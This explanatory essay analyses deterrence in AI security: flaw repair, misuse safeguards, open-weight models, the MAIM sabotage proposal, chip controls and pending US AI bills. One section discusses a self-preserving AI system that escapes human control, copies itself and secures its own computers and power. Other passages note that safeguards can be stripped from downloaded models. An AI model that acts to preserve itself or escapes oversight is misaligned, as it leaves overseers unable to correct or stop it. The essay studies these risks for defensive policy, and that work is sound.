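After a defender finds a flaw, somebody still has to write the fix and users have to install it. A large software company can assign engineers to write fixes, but smaller projects often have only a few volunteers. Attackers may even learn where to look from a public report of an unfixed flaw.

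*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how slower repair can cancel the benefit of discovering flaws faster. In a Stackelberg model, one player (here the defender) moves first and the other responds. The attacker stays away if the defender's rate of discovering flaws, multiplied by its rate of repairing them, reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 12, the discovery rate 3 and the repair rate 2, the product is 6 and the attacker attacks. Doubling the discovery rate alone would raise the product to 12 and deter the attack, but if the extra reports overwhelm the people doing repairs and halve their rate, the product stays at 6.

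The same model implies that a defender should usually invest in both discovery and repair. If the two cost the same per unit and start from zero, raising each rate to about 3.5 reaches the threshold for roughly half the cost of raising one to 12 and the other to 1. Where reported flaws are already waiting for fixes, spending on repairs may therefore deter more attacks than spending on finding more flaws. Past the threshold, more spending on either has no further benefit in the model. However, attackers have AI too, and a more capable attacker presumably raises the threshold.

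### What AI developers do about misuse

Hackers might misuse AI models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful aim, from cases in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Making models obedient does not prevent misuse, because an obedient model can still help someone commit a crime. How much it helps depends on the user's skill, the model's reliability, and the tools and information available.

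Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and run filters that look for such requests and for dangerous answers. These safeguards are mainly defense, since they can stop an attempt by someone who has never heard of them. They also deter by denial when people expect a refusal and don't bother to ask. A developer can also practice denial of means by offering its most dangerous capabilities only to customers it has vetted, such as security companies, and withholding them from everyone else.

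Identity checks mainly support deterrence by punishment. A user who has shown a passport knows that the police could find out who made a request. The checks can also keep out people who cannot or will not show an acceptable document.

An account ban mostly removes access, although it looks like a punishment. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has banned accounts used in Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. If the operators of such a campaign used ChatGPT to write articles under an invented journalist's name, and knew editors who would publish them, a ban would remove their access to ChatGPT but leave them the invented journalist and the editors.

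If the operators lost access to ChatGPT, they would still have the journalist they invented and their contacts with editors. They could also look for another account or another model. If a replacement is easy to get, a ban hardly changes their expected gain and gives them little reason to give up. Prosecution would be a far heavier penalty, but a government is unlikely to hand over people who work for it.

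Publishing the details of a campaign may do more than a ban to discourage the next one. A fake journalist is useful only while readers believe the journalist is real. Operators who expect to be exposed before their articles have much effect will expect the campaign to fail, so the threat of exposure works as deterrence by denial. This resembles Gregory Lewis's point about biological attacks meant to look like someone else's work.

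### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer can't check who is using the model, close an account or withdraw the copies, and skilled users can remove the built-in safeguards.

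In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory considered it impossible, at least for now, to keep people from getting dangerous help from AI. They called safeguards brittle and noted that downloadable models were not far behind the best commercial ones. The United States also has no control over what foreign developers release.

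Removable safeguards can still be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) compares releasing the same downloadable model with and without safeguards. The safeguards stop some opportunists, who won't make the effort to remove them, but they also hinder defensive work, such as looking for software flaws. Suppose opportunists would do 40 units of harm and the safeguards prevent half of it, a benefit of 20. If defensive work is worth 100 units and the safeguards slow it by 10 percent, the loss is 10 and the safeguards are worthwhile. If they slow it by 30 percent, the loss is 30 and the developer should leave them out. The paper's full calculation also includes other benefits of each release and the harm of being unable to take it back.

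A model's reputation for refusing deters only some of these opportunists from trying. A refusal blocks the others and may deter them from trying again.

### How a safeguard can reduce harm twice

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, combine the two effects in one formula. They study AI agents that act on behalf of banks and other firms, and the formula covers attacks whose harm nobody can reverse. They use "prevention" to mean removing a dangerous capability from an agent, for instance by giving it no permission to make payments.

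Call the fraction of the dangerous capability that remains r. The rate of successful attacks is proportional to r multiplied by the attacker's effort. The attacker chooses that effort. Its expected gain is proportional to r times the effort, while its costs rise with the square of the effort, so the best choice is an effort proportional to r. Leaving out the constants,

harm = r × effort = r × r = r².

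Removing half of the capability therefore cuts the harm to a quarter. Half of the attempts that would have succeeded now fail, and the attacker, seeing less to gain, also puts in half the effort. Only the reduction in effort is deterrence. Nagaraj and Lee describe their result as a formal version of deterrence by denial, and they find that blocking and deterrence contribute equally to the reduction in harm from any small increase in prevention.

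Nagaraj and Lee's result depends on their assumption that the attacker knows what the defender has done. If the defender removes the capability in secret, effort stays at 1 and the harm falls only to a half. The result also depends on how costs rise with effort. A criminal might well halve his effort if the return halves, but a government that needs one particular result might double its effort to make up for the blocked attempts, which would return the harm to its original level. The formula includes no threat of punishment, and their numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real attacks.

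Applying the formula to a chatbot's safeguards also requires assuming that the attacker has no other route. Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender watches and one that it doesn't. For misuse, the first could be a company's service and the second a downloaded model with its safeguards removed. If the two are equally useful, and the return from each grows with the square root of effort, the attacker divides its effort evenly. If safeguards then halve the usefulness of the company's service, the attacker puts 80 percent of its effort into the downloaded model. Total harm falls by only about 21 percent, rather than 75 percent, and harm done with the downloaded model rises by about 26 percent.

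### Can an AI itself be deterred?

Generous and colleagues also consider deterring a powerful AI system that has escaped human control, rather than a person or a government. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and that an escaped system probably wouldn't share human incentives. Sanctions and lawsuits don't deter software, and even military force might lose its effect once the system could copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity.

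The argument is stronger against punishment than against denial. Generous and colleagues describe the system as self-preserving, so it has its continued operation to lose, and a threat to shut it down could in principle influence it. But the threat is not credible if copies are running in places that nobody can reach. Denial requires less of the system. If it pursues a goal and predicts the results of its actions, it has some reason, whatever the goal, not to waste effort on attempts that it expects to fail. But nobody knows how reliably such a system would behave that way, so it would be unwise to depend on this.

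Defenses against an AI system can work without deterring it. An AI agent without permission to make payments can't make them, whether or not it responds to incentives. In the formula above, if the system's effort doesn't change, removing half of a dangerous capability still halves the harm.

Generous and colleagues propose monitoring for such systems, studying them on a computer with no network connection, and preparing teams and equipment in case one escapes. They also want more secrecy, because developers currently train AI models on published descriptions of methods for detecting malicious behavior. But secrecy would make the same defenses less useful for deterring human attackers, who can't be discouraged by a safeguard they don't know about. A developer could partly avoid this problem by announcing that it monitors for misuse while keeping the details private.

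## Deterring dangerous AI projects

Biological weapons and cyberattacks do harm when somebody uses them, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied deterrence to an earlier step, building a very powerful AI system. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

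Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival governments would sabotage such a project before it was finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

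The main proposed red line (a stated act that will trigger a response) is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A rival would respond first with covert sabotage. If the project continued, the rival could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. These steps give the target several chances to stop and let the rival find out whether a smaller attack is enough.

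*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the proposal, argues that AI projects are easy targets. Their data centers cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### Denial by striking first

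Most of these steps are deterrence by denial, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start it. The last step, attacking unrelated assets, is punishment, because it would hurt the target even if the project survived.

In ordinary denial, an army can wait at home for an invasion, but MAIM requires the deterring state to strike first, on a rival's territory, over something the rival may regard as research. The rival might retaliate, and might have nuclear weapons, so it may doubt that any state would carry out the threat. But the deterring state would still have a reason to strike when the time came, because the strike might stop the project. Retaliating for a destroyed city would not save the city. MAIM's threat is therefore harder to believe than an army's threat to defend its border, but easier to believe than some nuclear threats.

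Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Whether the target shares their view matters most for deterrence, because a government that considers its project legitimate is more likely to retaliate for an attack on it, and the saboteur has to consider that risk.

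### A prize of 1,000

In the original worked example, the prize was worth 100 to the attacker. World dominance would be worth far more. If the prize is 1,000 and nothing else changes, a government that is considering a project expects

0.6 × 1,000 − 10 − 0.2 × 150 = 560.

To deter the government by denial alone, its rivals would have to reduce the project's chance of success to below 0.04, compared with 0.4 for the smaller prize. To deter it by punishment alone, even if they raised the chance of retaliation to 0.5, they would have to inflict a loss of more than 1,180, nearly eight times the original 150.

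The prize may be smaller than this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to erode any lead. If the prize were 300, a chance of success below 0.13 would be enough to deter the project.

Fear of a rival makes it harder for a government to hold back. Suppose a government thinks that its rival has a 0.3 chance of building superintelligence first, and that it would lose 1,000 if this happened. If it holds back, its expected loss is 300. If it tries and fails, it faces the same expected loss. If it succeeds, it avoids that loss and also wins the prize, so success is worth 1,300 more than failure. Denial now has to reduce the chance of success to about 0.03, and punishment has to impose a loss of more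 than 1,540. Making the arrangement mutual helps because, if the government is confident that it could sabotage its rival's project too, the 0.3 falls and holding back becomes safer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the same fear as a prisoner's dilemma, but they attribute this reasoning to people who favor a race and reject it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) In the dilemma, two countries each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophes that would also hurt the winner, and that each country can influence whether the other races.

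Only the order of those payoffs matters, but the numbers help to show how sabotage could affect each country's choice. If the prospect of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5, a country that races alone gets 2.5, which is worse than the 3 it gets if neither races. But a country still prefers to race if the other is racing, since 0.5 is better than 0. Each will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to. If the prospect of sabotage lowers the payoff by more than 2, each will hold back whatever it expects the other to do.

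Weak sabotage threats therefore need to come with reassurance. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urged the United States to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, American talk of winning the race could do damage by giving Chinese leaders a reason to join it.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

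David Abecassis examined the proposal in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state must believe that its rivals are both able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the prospect of loss or gain must influence the state's decisions. Abecassis sees problems with the first six conditions and thinks the last may or may not hold.

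The most serious problem is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips may be spread over many sites with different owners and equipment, and operators could switch off the power before an attack spread far. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles. Abecassis adds that in tabletop exercises, where people play out a crisis, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

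Abecassis acknowledges that the exercises are weak evidence because the sample is small. Their results also depend on what the organizers assume about sabotage. The technical points are stronger. If they are right, sabotage would leave the chance of success well above 0.04. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to depend on threats against other assets, which is deterrence by punishment and carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

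A delay can still be enough if the aim is to finish first. A project that is six months ahead loses its lead if it is delayed by nine months and its rival by less than three. But if both sides keep sabotaging each other, the delays may cancel out. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments can set up a more stable system in which they verify what their rivals are doing. Delay would serve that purpose, but a project that continues more slowly has not been deterred.

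Rehman and colleagues raised a different problem. A government loses its program whether it stops the program itself or the program is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

This is a good objection if "stopping" means giving up AI altogether. But under MAIM, a government only has to stop short of fully automated research, so it can keep its data centers and existing AI systems. If it goes further, it may lose those too. Suppose that a failed project would cost the government data centers worth 300. In the example with a prize of 1,000 and no fear of a rival, a chance of success below about 0.26, rather than 0.04, would then deter it. The extra deterrence comes from the loss of ordinary business, so part of the deterrence is punishment. This extra deterrence applies only to attacks that destroy equipment, since a government can recover from a corrupted training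 run.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM is useful even against a government that will not stop. Such a government has to spend money on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. Others can also infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. These are real benefits, but slowing a determined rival is denial of means, not deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would race no matter the consequences if it expected this response. They offer no evidence for that, and it is the main point their critics dispute.

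### Retaliation, attribution and red lines

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which MAIM's name deliberately recalls. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM lacks nuclear deterrence's reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project before the project could threaten it. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The reply works for sabotage of the project itself, but not for threats against unrelated assets, which would be needed if sabotage failed. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the United States and China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

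Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, whoever the saboteur might be. This is true of deterrence by denial, and Joseph Nye made the same argument about cyberattacks. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and an anonymous attack does this poorly because the target might mistake it for a software fault or blame the wrong country. If the saboteur admits responsibility, the warning is clearer, but the target knows whom to retaliate against.

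The argument about red lines is harder to settle. Abecassis points out that companies automate AI research gradually, so it may never be obvious that one has crossed the line. A government could also cross it too quickly for anyone to respond. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would find it harder to observe their rivals' progress than the proposal assumes.

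Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

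The power grid is not a close comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a foreign government may not notice when the last human researcher stops making decisions. Something other than deterrence may also explain why no such blackout has happened. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI, so companies have been moving toward fully automated research for some time.

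Better monitoring would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get them. The state could get the process started by spying or by setting its red line at something easier to observe.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best general argument is that much of the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. If governments are going to sabotage each other anyway, it is better for them to discuss limits first. But it isn't certain that they will sabotage each other. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, they don't already seem to be threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects. A public policy of sabotage might encourage attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

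### Controlling chips

Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A chip factory or a big data center is far easier to see than a change in how a company does research. An earlier line also leaves more time to respond, but it would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

The United States already uses its position in the chip industry for denial of means. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip less advanced than its best products.

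Such controls make a project slower and more expensive, but here too a larger prize makes deterrence harder. With a prize of 1,000, the controls would have to raise the cost of an attempt above 570 to deter it, compared with 30 in the original example. A government that wants superintelligence that much will buy worse chips, smuggle better ones, or learn to make its own. The controls may still give the United States a longer lead, but they don't change China's aims.

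Smuggling shortens even the delay. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

Location checks could make chip smuggling harder. In one method, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If a chip that should be in Singapore doesn't reply quickly enough to a server near there, the seller can investigate.

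These checks could deter smugglers as well as catch them. A dealer who expects the seller to find missing chips and stop supplying more has less to gain from diverting them, and may also fear prosecution. An ordinary penalty may be enough, because dealers want money rather than world dominance. But the checks don't show what a chip is doing, and a Chinese company could avoid detection by renting chips in a third country without moving them. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore combine location checks with inspections of data centers.

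### Threatening sanctions for stolen models

A government could avoid much of the expense of training a model by stealing its weights. It would still need chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than it would need to train one from scratch.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would most improve AI security. The experts rated a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities. The United States had not said how it would respond if a foreign government stole model weights or attacked a data center, and because private companies own both, an attacker might expect no response. Gekker and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties, with a detailed secret plan and a shorter, vaguer public warning.

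Sanctions for stealing a model's weights would be deterrence by punishment, since they don't get the weights back. According to Gekker and colleagues, the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. This difficulty matters less for sanctions that the United States can impose alone than for those that need allies.

Better security would make the sanctions more effective. Suppose the weights are worth 1,000 to a thief, an attempt costs 10 and has a 0.3 chance of success, and the victim has a 0.5 chance of identifying the thief and imposing sanctions. The sanctions have to cost the thief more than 580 to deter the attempt. If better security halves the chance of success, sanctions that cost more than 280 are enough. The United States trades enough with China to threaten sanctions of this size, but not with North Korea.

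Gekker and colleagues also want to deter sabotage of American AI, which conflicts with MAIM. MAIM works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. An American threat that stopped China from sabotaging American data centers would remove one of American companies' reasons to hold back. The United States could try to deter theft while tolerating some risk of sabotage, but the same security measures often protect against both.

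### Blocking a model or suing its developer

A government has much more control over AI companies in its own country. It knows who they are and can inspect and fine them. The companies usually don't want their models to do harm, so the problem is to stop them from taking risks for profit or speed.

In November 2026 three members of Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes fines for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. In the discussion draft that followed, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block the release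 of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Blocking a model's release is defense, but it also deters by denial if developers know the standards in advance, because a company won't want to spend billions of dollars on a model it can't release. Liability deters by punishment, which leaves companies free to decide how to make their models safe and doesn't require a regulator to recognize the danger beforehand. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate draft from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

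Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company is worth 100 and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs 10,000. The expected harm is 100, but the company's expected loss from lawsuits is at most 1. The company will release the model if it expects to earn 5 from it. The power to block a release doesn't have this limit, but it depends on evaluators finding the danger in time. Liability may be enough for harms that a company can afford to pay for.

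The draft is also relevant to MAIM's red line, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

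Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A rule that covered only releases could miss automated research, because a company can do this research with a model it never releases. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use matter more for that danger.

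If Chinese officials believed that American law prevented companies from automating AI research, they would have less reason to fear an American breakthrough, and their own restraint would be less risky. In the earlier example, this would lower the 0.3 chance that the rival succeeds first. But Chinese officials would need a way to check that American companies were obeying the law, and evaluators who report only to the US government would not provide it.
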